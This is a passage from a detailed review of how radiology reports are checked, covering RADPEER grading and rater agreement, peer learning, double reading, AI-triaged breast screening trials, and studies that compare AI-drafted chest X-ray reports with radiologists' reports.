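kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two radiologists each refer half of all cases to a committee. They would agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.20 means they agree on 60%.

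*Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) is the most direct test of RADPEER. Researchers gave 21 specialist radiologists 25 cases from a hospital's quality database, with the original reports and radiologists' names removed. The reviewers saw the images, the reason for each examination and a description of the discrepancy. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.11 on the full scale and 0.20 on whether a case deserved a 3 or 4, the grades that led to further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, the reviewers didn't agree that there had been a discrepancy.

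That sample was small and contained only disputed cases, which are harder to grade than everyday work. Other studies have found much better agreement. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, two radiologists scored the differences between original reports and specialist second opinions, and their scores agreed with a kappa of 0.67. A similar study, *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, reported a kappa of 0.93.

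Grading was easier in both of those studies because radiologists were comparing one report with another, and in the myeloma study 46 of the 70 pairs showed no discrepancy. Agreement on RADPEER can be good when a few graders from the same field compare two texts, but it is poor when many radiologists must decide from the images how forgivable a known problem is.

Low agreement causes trouble for any target such as "under 1% grade 3b". Imagine that two graders each review the same 1,000 reports and each give a 3b to exactly 10. Both would report a rate of 1%. The number of reports that both of them graded 3b is

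1,000 × (*r*² + kappa × *r* × (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the share that each grader calls 3b, here 0.01. The table applies this formula to the kappas from the three studies, on the assumption that they would hold for this one decision.

| Kappa | Both graders give 3b | At least one grader gives 3b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 reports (0.2%) | 18 reports (1.8%) |
| 0.67 | 7 reports (0.7%) | 13 reports (1.3%) |
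| 0.93 | 9 reports (0.9%) | 11 reports (1.1%) |

With a kappa of 0.20, the two graders would still agree on 98% of all reports, because they both pass nearly all of them. But they would mostly pick out different reports as having serious errors. Given the same reports, a hospital that counts an error only when both graders call it 3b would meet the target easily, while one that counts every 3b from either grader would miss it by a wide margin.

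Reviewers also differ in how strictly they grade, so a department could meet the target by changing its reviewers. Committee review only partly solves this problem. The committee can lower a harsh grade, but RADPEER does not automatically hold a serious error for committee review if the first reviewer graded it 1. Chance adds further uncertainty. Edmonton's rate of 0.6%, based on 1,705 reviews, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.3–1.1%, so the true rate could still have been 1% or higher.

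### Other ways to sort errors

Moscow's health department uses a simpler scale for its outpatient hospitals. Its four grades are no discrepancy, general remarks (on terminology, for example), clinically insignificant discrepancy and clinically significant discrepancy. A discrepancy is clinically significant if it could affect treatment or quality of life. Graders don't have to judge whether a miss was understandable, as they do with RADPEER, which removes one source of disagreement. If one expert considers a discrepancy significant, a second reviews the case, and a third decides if the first two disagree.

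British hospitals hold discrepancy meetings, where radiologists discuss errors that they or other doctors have come across. In *Evidence-based anatomical review areas derived from systematic analysis of cases*, Chin, Weir-McCall and colleagues (2017) analysed 561 errors from six years of these meetings in Dundee. The hospital sorted errors by type, separating missed abnormalities, false positives and misclassifications (a metastasis called a cyst, for instance) from failures of communication or technique. It did not grade their severity. Chin and colleagues call grading by clinical importance "entirely subjective", because the same error can be trivial in one patient and serious in another. They also argue that knowing where in the body colleagues miss things helps a radiologist avoid repeating the mistake, while a severity grade doesn't.

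A hospital deciding whether reports are safe enough to rely on can't ignore severity, even though a list of commonly missed sites makes a better teaching tool. A more practical answer is to define severity tightly. In *Validation of an informatics tool to assess resident’s progress*, a hospital counted a discrepancy in a trainee's report as clinically significant if the finding was on a list of critical findings or if it changed the patient's treatment or tests. The hospital's scale also grades mistakes and omissions separately, which RADPEER doesn't do.

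### Invented findings fit the scale badly

RADPEER's grades are worded for cases in which the radiologist failed to see or recognise something. Grade 2 is an "understandable miss", and grade 3 is for diagnoses that "should be made most of the time". The College's guide also lets reviewers grade overcalls (findings reported in error), but only two of its 29 example cases are clearly overcalls. One is the newborn's skin fold, and the other is harmless calcium in breast arteries, for which a woman was called back after screening.

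This emphasis on misses matches the errors that radiologists usually find in each other's work. In Dundee, false positives made up between 2.5% and 8% of errors in reading the images, depending on the part of the body. In Edmonton, 10 of the 12 disagreements were misses and one was a false positive. In the last, the radiologist had dictated the wrong patient history for a kidney scan. Records like these probably undercount false positives, since a later scan that shows a growing tumour draws more attention to the old report than one that shows nothing.

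A reviewer can apply the scale to an overcall by asking how easily the image could have misled someone. Skin folds resemble the edge of a collapsed lung, so mistaking them for a pneumothorax is understandable. The invented pneumothorax in the breathless woman's draft report could receive a 3b, because nothing on her X-ray looked like one and a doctor might have put in a chest drain.

The draft's phrase "unchanged from the prior radiograph" is harder to grade. The model had no earlier image, so nobody can say whether a competent radiologist would have made the same mistake. None of the three reasons on RADPEER's form fits it well either. The model did not overlook or misinterpret anything in the image, and "communication" would group a made-up comparison with an unclear sentence. Researchers already grade AI drafts with RADPEER, but a hospital that does so needs another category for content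 with no source in the images or the patient's record. Otherwise, reviewers will either give such content a grade that doesn't fit or leave it out.

### From scores to peer learning

In 2015 the US Institute of Medicine called for a culture in which doctors could discuss diagnostic errors without fear of punishment. David Larson, a radiologist at Stanford, and colleagues responded in 2017 by proposing that radiology replace scoring with "peer learning", a proposal summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Peer feedback, learning, and improvement*. RSNA's *Peer Learning Across the Globe* describes how radiologists volunteer cases to a designated leader, who sends feedback and presents the most useful cases at a conference without naming anyone. The cases include errors and "great calls", in which a radiologist spotted something difficult.

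*Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes the move from graded peer review to peer learning at Einstein Healthcare Network in Philadelphia. In 2018, radiologists there graded randomly chosen cases on a scale based on RADPEER and found five significant discrepancies in the whole year. In 2019, they submitted 416 peer-learning cases.

The gap between 5 and 416 is partly due to what was counted. The 5 were discrepancies of grade 2b or worse that a committee had confirmed. The 416 included errors of any severity and 146 great calls, which are not errors. Removing the great calls leaves 270 learning cases, of which 187 concerned perception. Nobody knows how many would have been graded 2b or worse, because the department stopped asking radiologists to mark clinical significance.

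Radiologists at Lahey recorded 64 discrepancies in ten months under RADPEER and 488 in ten months of peer learning, along with 396 great calls. They also discussed 286 cases at conferences, up from 47 under RADPEER. In Leeds, fewer than a dozen radiologists used to attend discrepancy meetings, which covered about 20 cases a year. The department relaunched them as educational meetings in 2011. According to *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful*, 40–50% of its senior radiologists then came to each meeting, and the share who submitted at least one case a year rose from 45% to 72% over five years.

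Radiologists generally prefer the new system. All 22 who took part in Philadelphia answered a survey, and 17 agreed that the new system gave them more opportunities to learn. Nine found the old system easier to use. Several feared that managers would use the much larger number of recorded errors to judge them, until the department's chair promised not to calculate error rates.

Higher participation doesn't prove that patients receive better reports, and none of these three departments measured whether radiologists made fewer errors afterwards. In the Moscow programme, which combined external review with online courses and support from specialists, clinically significant discrepancies fell from 6.4% to 2.8% of reviewed examinations in a year. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed, such as the hospitals' greater use of contrast dye in CT.

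The main objection to peer learning is that it can't produce an error rate. Radiologists submit the cases that interest them, and nobody counts the reports they looked at and found correct. An increase in submitted errors could mean that reports are getting worse or that radiologists are becoming more candid. Lee and colleagues accept that their data can't do what random review was meant to do, and Larson acknowledges in Orenstein's article that administrators often want numbers.

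Supporters of peer learning reply that the old scores had little value. Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, conclude that nobody has shown score-based review to be a valid measure of a radiologist's performance. It also rarely identified poor performers, according to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*. The evidence on grading supports their criticism of unblinded grading by colleagues, but it is not evidence against measuring performance in general. In Moscow, reviewers from outside the hospitals graded a random sample and traced 90% of the flawed examinations to 11% of the radiologists and 17% of the technicians. A department can use peer learning for teaching and grade a separate random, blinded sample to measure performance.

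The College now plans to combine scoring and learning in one product. In June 2026 it announced that RADPEER QI would replace RADPEER, with a launch due that summer. The new system keeps the existing peer-review workflow and adds tools for tracking learning cases and organising conferences, a role for a peer-learning leader, and a redesigned interface. Departments should find it easier to run both scoring and learning, but none of the announced features would hide the first report from a reviewer, help two reviewers give the same grade, or deal with machine-written drafts.

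### When the author is a machine

The social problems of peer review mostly disappear when a radiologist grades an AI draft. A low grade can't harm a colleague's career or cause resentment, so the reviewer has no personal reason to be lenient. This holds only if the hospital keeps the model's unedited draft and grades that version. Once a radiologist has edited and signed the text, a low grade is again a criticism of a colleague, who let the error through. A reviewer might also grade a draft more harshly because a machine wrote it. Hiding the author would reduce that bias, though the writing style may still reveal that the draft came from a machine.

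Small numbers are less of a problem when a model writes the drafts. Philadelphia's five significant discrepancies in a year were spread over about 25 radiologists, far too few to assess any one of them. A single version of a model may write thousands of drafts, and every graded draft adds to the hospital's evidence about that version. The count has to start again when the developer changes the model.

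A reviewer who reads the draft before looking at the images may be inclined to agree with it, whoever wrote it. Two reviewers can still disagree about whether an error is a 2b or a 3b, and a large share of normal examinations will make the error rate look low. Peer learning still gives no error rate, and its conferences won't change the model unless the developer retrains it, though the radiologists who attend can learn which mistakes to look for.

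When a person writes the report, the distinction between grades 2 and 3 is partly a judgement about blame, since a 2b error is more forgivable than a 3b even though both are likely to affect the patient. A model can't be blamed, but a radiologist checks its drafts, so the distinction instead indicates how likely an error is to be caught. The radiologist should usually notice a 3b miss. Many radiologists would make a 2b miss themselves, such as overlooking a subtle pancreatic mass, so it is more likely to reach the signed report. A hospital that tracks only 3b errors in its drafts would overlook the significant errors that radiologists are least likely to catch.

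## Does a second reader catch the first reader's errors?

RADPEER reviews take place after a report has gone out, so they seldom help the patient whose scan was misread, whereas a second reading before the report becomes final can. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) cites a survey in which Norwegian radiologists double-read about a third of all examinations. Second readers find errors, but in most studies that measured this, they found fewer than half of the abnormalities that the first reader had missed.

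### Three kinds of second reading

"Double reading" covers several arrangements, which differ mainly in what the second reader sees and in who settles a disagreement.

| Design | What the second reader sees | Who settles a disagreement | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent double reading with arbitration | The images only | A third reader or a panel | Breast screening |
| Second reading with the first result visible | The images and a colleague's report | The two radiologists, or the second alone | Second opinions and difficult cases |
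| Senior review of a preliminary report | The images and a trainee's report | The senior radiologist | Overnight scans in teaching hospitals |

Checking an AI draft is most like a senior radiologist's review of a trainee's preliminary report. In both cases, the radiologist starts from a complete text, can change any part of it, and takes responsibility for the final report by signing it.

Trainee reports differ from AI drafts, though. Doctors treat patients overnight based on a trainee's report, while a radiologist normally signs an AI draft before it is used. A senior radiologist can ask a trainee what she saw and will check a beginner's work more closely. Trainees also have little reason to describe a comparison with an earlier scan when there was no earlier scan.

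### The arithmetic of two readers

Suppose a set of scans contains 1,000 significant findings and each of two readers misses 10% of them. The first reader misses 100. If the second reader's misses are unrelated to the first's, the second also misses 10% of those 100, so 10 findings (1%) escape both. If the second reader instead misses half of what the first missed, 50 findings (5%) escape both. In general:

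share missed by both = share the first reader misses × share of those that the second reader also misses

The 1% figure assumes that the two readers' errors are statistically independent. Having them work in separate rooms without seeing each other's reports doesn't guarantee this, because some findings are so faint that almost everyone misses them. If 900 of the 1,000 findings are easy and each reader misses 2% of them, while the other 100 are hard and each reader misses 82%, each reader still misses 10% overall (18 easy findings and 82 hard ones). But both readers miss about 67 of the hard findings and almost none of the easy ones, so the pair misses nearly 7% of all findings even though neither reader has influenced the other.

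Published studies fit this second description much better. The first five rows of the table use figures that Geijer and Geijer collected, and the last uses figures from *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a study of Dutch breast screening. The fourth column shows what two readers would have found if their misses had been independent, and the fifth shows how much of what one reader missed was found by adding a second.

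| Target | One reader found | Two readers found | Expected if independent | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 33% | 46% | 55% | 19% |
| Lung nodules on CT | 50% | 63% | 75% | 26% |
| Lung nodules on low-dose CT | 54% | 67% | 79% | 28% |
| Abnormalities on barium X-rays of the bowel | 68% | 82% | 90% | 44% |
| Breast cancer on MRI | 80% | 91% | 96% | 55% |
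| Breast cancer on screening mammograms | 64% | 69% | 87% | 13% |

In every row, two readers missed more than they would have if their errors were independent, and the second reader caught more than half of the first reader's misses only in breast MRI. Several of the studies were small, and the low-dose CT study drew all 457 of its nodules from nine patients. Researchers also chose abnormalities that radiologists often miss, so second readers may do better with more obvious errors. Even so, it is fairly optimistic to assume that a second reader will catch half of the first reader's misses when the abnormalities are subtle.

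A second reader can add false findings too. If the final result is positive whenever either reader reports something, the pair keeps both readers' false alarms. In a British study of CT scans of the colon, a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 11 to 12 and the number of false positives from 5 to 10. In the chest X-ray study, double reading lowered the share of healthy people correctly cleared from 92% to 87%. When the two radiologists looked at the films together and agreed on an answer, that share stayed at 92%, but they found only 37% of the cancers.

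Arbitration is meant to keep the extra findings from a second reading without the extra false alarms. In a 1978 experiment, eight radiologists each read 100 chest X-rays, and the researchers combined their readings in different ways. Letting a third radiologist's independent reading decide whenever two disagreed was the most effective method, reducing errors by 37%.

### Second readings in everyday practice

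Geijer and Geijer found 46 studies of double reading, excluding those solely about mammography, screening or trainees. Rates of significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4%, when neuroradiologists re-read emergency head CTs, to 22%, when specialists at a children's hospital re-read scans of patients referred there. The studies defined a significant discrepancy so differently that Geijer and Geijer did not pool their results.

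The main question was what happens when a second radiologist, who can see the first report, checks an examination before the report is final. Only two studies came close to testing this. In one, a second reader disagreed with 30% of 512 CT reports on patients with abdominal or pelvic injuries, but the disagreements changed care for only 2.3% of the patients. In the other, a cancer hospital reinterpreted 143 body CTs from elsewhere and had major disagreements with 17% of the reports, which changed treatment in 3% of cases.

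A Norwegian study is arguably closer to checking a draft than either of these. Lauritzen, Andersen and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologist-initiated double reading of abdominal CT*, compared the preliminary and final reports of 1,071 consecutive double-read CTs at five public hospitals. A qualified radiologist had written each preliminary report and asked a colleague for a second reading. Experienced surgeons then judged how much each change mattered.

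The surgeons rated the changes as clinically important in 146 reports (14%). Three of these changes called for immediate action, 35 implied a different treatment and 108 called for further investigation. A parallel study of 1,023 chest CTs found important changes in 9%. Neither figure is an error rate for ordinary reports, because radiologists chose which scans were read twice and probably chose the harder ones.

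In 81% of the abdominal reports with important changes, the second reading made the reported findings more serious. Corrections of that kind would help with an AI draft that tends to leave findings out. The result provides less evidence on whether reviewers delete false findings, which they would also need to do with an AI draft.

Expertise mattered in these studies too. Second readers made important changes to the Norwegian abdominal CT reports more often when they specialised in abdominal imaging, and less often when the first reader did. An American department had abdominal radiologists check after-hours body CTs. Those who worked mainly in abdominal imaging reported major discrepancies in 4.4% of cases, compared with 2.0% for those who practised it as a secondary field. If the cases were similar, the second group missed about half of the major discrepancies that the first would have reported.

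A second reader's changes don't always improve a report. In most of these studies, the second reader's opinion was also the reference standard, so the second reader was right by definition. Two studies could check some of the disagreements against a final diagnosis or other reference standard. Among those disagreements, the second reading was more accurate for 84% of brain and spine scans and 90% of children's scans. In the remaining 10–16%, the second reading was no more accurate, and some of those changes may have replaced a correct report with a wrong one.

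At the Norwegian rate of one examination in three, double reading took up an estimated 20–25% of all radiologists' working hours in the hospitals concerned. Geijer and Geijer suggest reserving it for high-risk examinations and, where possible, sending scans directly to a specialist.

### Tiredness and influence in breast screening

Breast screening provides much larger studies of how two readers work together. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They read the images in batches, and if both used the same order and their attention faded over a batch, they would be least alert for the same women. The CO-OPS trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), tested a simple remedy, which was to reverse the order for the second reader. It randomised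 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, to a second reading in either the same order as the first or the opposite order.

Having the two readers read a batch in opposite orders made almost no difference. They detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and disagreed about 3.43% and 3.48% of women respectively. Individual readers recalled fewer women as they worked through a batch, from 6.4% at the start to 4.6% by the fortieth case, while their cancer detection rate stayed level. They apparently became more selective without missing more cancers.

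Fading attention over a batch therefore can't explain why two readers miss the same cancers. The trial doesn't rule out fatigue over a whole shift, because 40 cases take only 20–30 minutes and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did not control working hours or breaks.

The same trial also yielded evidence on whether a visible first result influences the second reader. The screening software can hide the first reader's decision, and it did so for 34% of women. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two conditions in 1,119,191 women. For a woman's first screening, they estimated that:

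- after a recall by the first reader, the second reader also recalled the woman 69.8% of the time when the decision was hidden and 74.7% when it was visible;
- after a decision not to recall, the second reader recalled the woman 2.3% of the time in both conditions.

Second readers seem to have followed some recalls when they could see the first reader's decision, but seeing an all-clear did not make them less likely to recall a woman. Following a recall matters because cases on which both readers agree usually skip arbitration, where a panel might have spared the woman further tests. Of the women finally recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the first decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible. Centres mostly chose one condition or the other, so differences between centres may account for part of this gap. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded,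 which the blinding can't easily explain.

A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite suggests a larger drop in detection. Screening there detected 83.1% of cancers when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision and 75.5% when not. That programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, so a second reader who deferred to a mistaken all-clear could cause a cancer to be missed. In England the figures were 82.4% and 82.6%, effectively the same. Readers influenced each other in both programmes, but only the Dutch figures suggest that seeing the first reader's "normal" leads the second to miss cancers.

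### When AI decides who gets a second reader

The Swedish MASAI trial went further and removed the second radiologist from most readings. An AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1–9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

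Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Some are new tumours, and others are cancers the readers missed.

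| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates, from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), correspond to about 82 women in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did, but the 12% difference in its favour could be chance. The medical reference service epocrates notes that the increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

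MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can safely drop many second human readings if it adds a good AI system. It doesn't show that a single radiologist is as good as two, because the system also marked suspicious areas and so did part of a second reader's job. The trial also can't separate the effect of this marking from the effect of the triage.

The triage also withholds the second radiologist from cases that the system scores as low risk, which include any cancer it can't recognise. The study of model versions found that version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87% of cancers found at screening but to only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the other 55%. Many of those tumours may not have been visible to anyone, so 55% is an upper limit on the share of interval cancers that could be missed because of the rule. England began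 a trial of AI-assisted breast screening in November 2026, and CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### Why screening results transfer only partly to written reports

A screening reader decides only whether to recall the woman, so a computer can compare two readers' decisions and send every disagreement to arbitration. In CO-OPS, this happened for about 3.5% of women. A written report contains many statements, and two reports can differ on any of them, as the Montreal neuroradiologists' reports did. Someone would have to find the differences, either by reading both reports or by using software, and then decide which ones needed a third opinion.

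Combining two reports is also harder than combining two recall decisions. Keeping every finding from either the draft or the radiologist's own report would preserve every hallucination, while keeping only the findings in both would lose whatever the draft had left out, so each difference needs its own decision. Moscow's reviewers avoided some of this work by asking only whether each report contained a clinically significant discrepancy, and Morozov and colleagues used a third expert only when the first two disagreed. That works for auditing finished reports, but it doesn't produce a corrected text.

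Screening programmes can also measure their misses. Biopsies confirm the cancers they find, and many missed cancers are diagnosed before the next screening round, as interval cancers. Hospitals seldom have that kind of follow-up for other imaging reports.

The first result may also influence the second reader differently. More than 94% of first readings in the English data were all-clears, so the second reader learned little from seeing one. A draft that describes a particular patient's lungs, heart and bones gives the reviewer far more to agree with, and the reviewer may also be prone to automation bias. The size of the loss in breast screening probably won't apply to reports, but the general lesson that two readers miss many of the same things still should, because it comes from how hard the abnormalities are to see.

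### Senior review of trainees' reports

Studies of overnight reporting offer the closest parallel to checking AI drafts. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, studied 993 consecutive overnight CT and MRI examinations at Nottingham University Hospitals during three weeks in 2022. Eleven trainees wrote the preliminary reports, and 48 senior radiologists reviewed them the next morning.

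The senior radiologists disagreed with 144 reports (14.5%). Eighteen discrepancies (1.8%) were major, meaning the trainee had missed a critical finding that would change treatment and might affect the patient in the long term. Another 38 (3.8%) could have influenced immediate care but were unlikely to cause lasting harm. In 45 of these 56 cases, the trainee had not mentioned the finding. The overall disagreement rate ranged from 5.4% for scans of blood vessels to 21.6% for scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis, but it did not clearly vary with the hour of the night or the trainee's seniority.

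The RADPEER-graded study of 1,250 trainee-reported CTs, from Pondicherry in India, had almost the same overall discrepancy rate (14%). Its errors are relevant to AI drafts because 65 of the 175 discrepancies (37%) were overcalls, such as harmless abdominal calcium reported as possible cancer. Senior radiologists evidently remove findings as well as add them. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* also reports that discrepancies fell steadily with seniority, from 18% in the first year of training to 7% in the third. But the yearly counts include only 152 of the 175 discrepancies, so the trend is less certain than it looks.

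Rates are much lower when researchers count only the discrepancies with visible consequences. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) counted patients at a large emergency department in Seoul whom the hospital had sent home and then contacted because a senior radiologist disagreed with the trainee's report. This happened to 759 of 171,419 patients, or 0.4%. The hospital could trace what happened to 686 of them. It admitted 147, and 41 had an adverse outcome, which was a delayed operation in all but one case. An AI draft would avoid this kind of harm only if nobody acted on it before a radiologist signed it.

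All three studies counted only the errors that the senior radiologist noticed. If the trainee and the senior radiologist both overlooked a tumour, their reports agreed and the case counted as correct. Nobody in Nottingham or Pondicherry re-read the images without seeing the earlier reports. The Nottingham researchers checked patients' records two years later and found no documented harm, but they checked only patients whose reports had shown a discrepancy, so they could not have found an error that both readers had missed.

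The Nottingham figure of 5.6% for the more serious discrepancies is therefore the trainees' rate of serious errors multiplied by the share that the senior radiologists caught, assuming that their corrections were right. If they caught 80%, the trainees made serious errors in 7% of reports, and 1.4% of final reports still contained one. If they caught half, those figures were 11.2% and 5.6%. Similarly, a hospital that counts how often its radiologists correct AI drafts can't tell from that count alone whether a fall in corrections means that the drafts have improved or that the radiologists are checking them less carefully.

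## How do machine-written reports compare with radiologists' reports?

A count of radiologists' corrections can't show how many errors a draft contained, so the drafts themselves have to be graded. Researchers usually mix machine-written reports with radiologists' original reports on the same examinations, hide the authorship and ask other radiologists to grade them all. Reports from the best specialised chest X-ray systems score nearly as well as radiologists' routine reports, and one system's reports have scored better. Most other chest X-ray systems do clearly worse, and there is much less evidence on CT and MRI.

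### The Seoul comparison

Lim and colleagues tested five models on the same 478 adults, who came to their Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. Each patient had a frontal chest X-ray and a chest CT on the same day. AIRead, MAIRA-2, MedGemma, Alibaba's Lingshu and Harvard's MedVersa each wrote a report from the X-ray alone.

Three thoracic radiologists then graded each patient's five drafts and the report the hospital had issued. They could see the X-ray but not the source of each report, and nobody reviewed the CTs for the study until the grading was over. The percentages in the table are shares of 1,434 gradings (three per patient), or 1,425 for hallucinations.

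| Share of gradings | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADPEER 3b | 13.9% | 5.3% | 16.8% | 24.5% | 25.9% | 43.0% |
| RADPEER 2b or 3b | 30.3% | 20.3% | 27.9% | 36.8% | 38.4% | 57.1% |
| Acceptable with minor changes or none | 74.3% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 63.7% | 41.1% |
| Acceptable unchanged | 43.5% | 58.2% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 39.7% | 25.3% |
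| Contains a hallucination | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Clear language | 78.1% | 82.9% | 69.7% | 78.4% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

AIRead's rate of 3b errors was less than half the radiologists' rate, while Lingshu's was three times the radiologists' rate. The error rate of AI reports therefore depends on which model wrote them, even when the X-rays are the same.

Clear writing did not indicate accuracy. Lingshu had nearly the highest score for language but the worst score on every other measure except hallucinations. It missed all nine cases of pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), including a large one in a 26-year-old man. MedGemma came closer to the radiologists on accuracy but wrote long lists of possibilities. It described the same man's compressed lung as a possible tumour, infection, fluid or consolidation.

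The hallucination figures use the narrow definition, so they leave out ordinary false findings. For example, Lingshu reported a breathing tube that was not there in a 66-year-old woman with fever. Lim and colleagues classed this as a false positive, not a hallucination, because an X-ray can show a tube. The radiologists' only "hallucination" was a false positive that one grader had mislabelled.

MAIRA-2's 17.4% is partly due to how it was tested. The model can use earlier images and reports, but Lim and colleagues gave it none. In a hospital that supplied them, many of the model's comparisons would at least have had a source.

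### How secure is AIRead's lead?

After the grading, radiologists checked the CTs for 15 kinds of abnormality, and software extracted the abnormalities in each report. AIRead's reports included more of the real abnormalities than the radiologists' reports did, but also more false alarms, as these counts from Lim and colleagues show.

| Finding | Patients with it on CT | Found by radiologists | Found by AIRead | Radiologists' false alarms | AIRead's false alarms |
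|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (such as pneumonia) | 257 | 156 | 200 | 33 | 65 |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 87 | 138 | 7 | 22 |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 23 | 41 | 11 | 46 |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 16 | 65 | 7 | 89 |

AIRead found 51 more effusions but raised 15 more false alarms, a trade-off most emergency physicians would probably accept. It also found 49 more enlarged hearts, but with 82 more false alarms. The graders could check the reports only against the X-ray, so they may have accepted false alarms that looked plausible on it.

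Reporting style accounts for some of the difference. Korean radiologists write tersely, and with a median of five words per report they probably left out abnormalities they had seen but thought unimportant. They are unlikely to have overlooked 59 of 75 enlarged hearts. A report that mentions more abnormalities will score higher on sensitivity even if its author didn't detect more. Lim and colleagues add that graders used to short reports may have favoured that style, and that one grader consistently marked MedGemma down for clarity.

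The doctors' strike may also have made the radiologists look worse than usual, but it can't explain AIRead's lead. From March 2024, board-certified radiologists covered the emergency department on top of their normal duties, and 15.8% of the gradings of their reports were 3b. But trainees had written 358 of the 478 reports, mostly before the strike, and 13.3% of the gradings of those were 3b, compared with 5.6% for AIRead on the same cases. Some radiologists may also have finalised their reports after seeing the CT, which would have improved their grades.

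However, the test setting was closer to AIRead's data than to the other models' data. According to Lim and colleagues, AIRead's developers collected about 14 million X-rays with reports from 11 large Korean hospitals and from hospitals and clinics in the United States. MedGemma and MedVersa were trained to report chest X-rays mainly on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single hospital in Boston.

The study's two senior authors also have a financial interest in the result. Both own shares in Soombit.ai, the company that makes AIRead, where one is chief technical officer and the other is medical director. Lim and colleagues state that Lim, who has no ties to the company, managed and analysed the data, and that the two senior authors did neither. But the senior authors helped to design the study, and Lim was one of the three graders.

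The graders seldom agreed on which AIRead reports contained serious errors. Their kappa for 3b grades was 0.07 for AIRead, 0.21 for the radiologists and 0.47 for Lingshu. This means that when one grader gave a report a 3b, the chance that another did too was 12% for AIRead, 32% for the radiologists and 70% for Lingshu. Most graders noticed Lingshu's serious errors, but nearly all of AIRead's were reported by only one grader each. AIRead's true rate of serious errors could therefore be lower than 5.3%, or higher if most graders missed subtle errors.

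These points make the size of AIRead's lead uncertain, but probably not its rank among the five models. An independent group would need to repeat the comparison in another country, with radiologists who write fuller reports. AIRead is a research system that no regulator has cleared for clinical use.

### Findings that models and radiologists both miss

Almost every report source in the Seoul study did poorly at identifying some abnormalities. The table gives the number of patients in whom each source mentioned a finding that was present on CT.

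| Finding | Patients with it on CT | Radiologists | AIRead | Best of the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the heart | 59 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Very small scattered (miliary) nodules | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aortic aneurysm | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Free air in the abdomen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cavity in the lung | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Emphysema | 84 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| Widened mediastinum (central chest) | 19 | 4 | 11 | 3 |

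Some of these misses, including the emphysema, miliary nodules and free abdominal air, probably reflect the limits of X-rays rather than mistakes. Missed aneurysms and masses in the central chest are more worrying because they can kill a patient if doctors recognise them late. The numbers are very small, so although AIRead found two aneurysms, with nine false alarms, this doesn't establish that it is better at finding them.

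Machine-written drafts look more promising for a widened mediastinum. AIRead reported it in 11 of 19 patients with only four false alarms, while the radiologists reported it in four of the 19 with three false alarms. A draft that mentions such a finding could prompt a radiologist to look again. A draft wouldn't help in this way with fluid around the heart, because the model and the radiologist are both likely to miss it. A radiologist's review can't be expected to catch that kind of omission, so the patient needs a different test.

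### MAIRA-X and the omission gap

*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* describes a test of MAIRA-X, which Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed from MAIRA-2. Unlike the models in Seoul, MAIRA-X uses the side view, the previous X-ray and the clinical notes. The researchers selected 600 examinations: 300 that matched the expected everyday workload and 300 that each showed at least one line or tube, such as a feeding tube or a catheter in a large vein.

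Nine radiologists took part, with three reviewing each examination. They saw both the original report and the AI report without knowing which was which, corrected any mistakes and gave each report a score:

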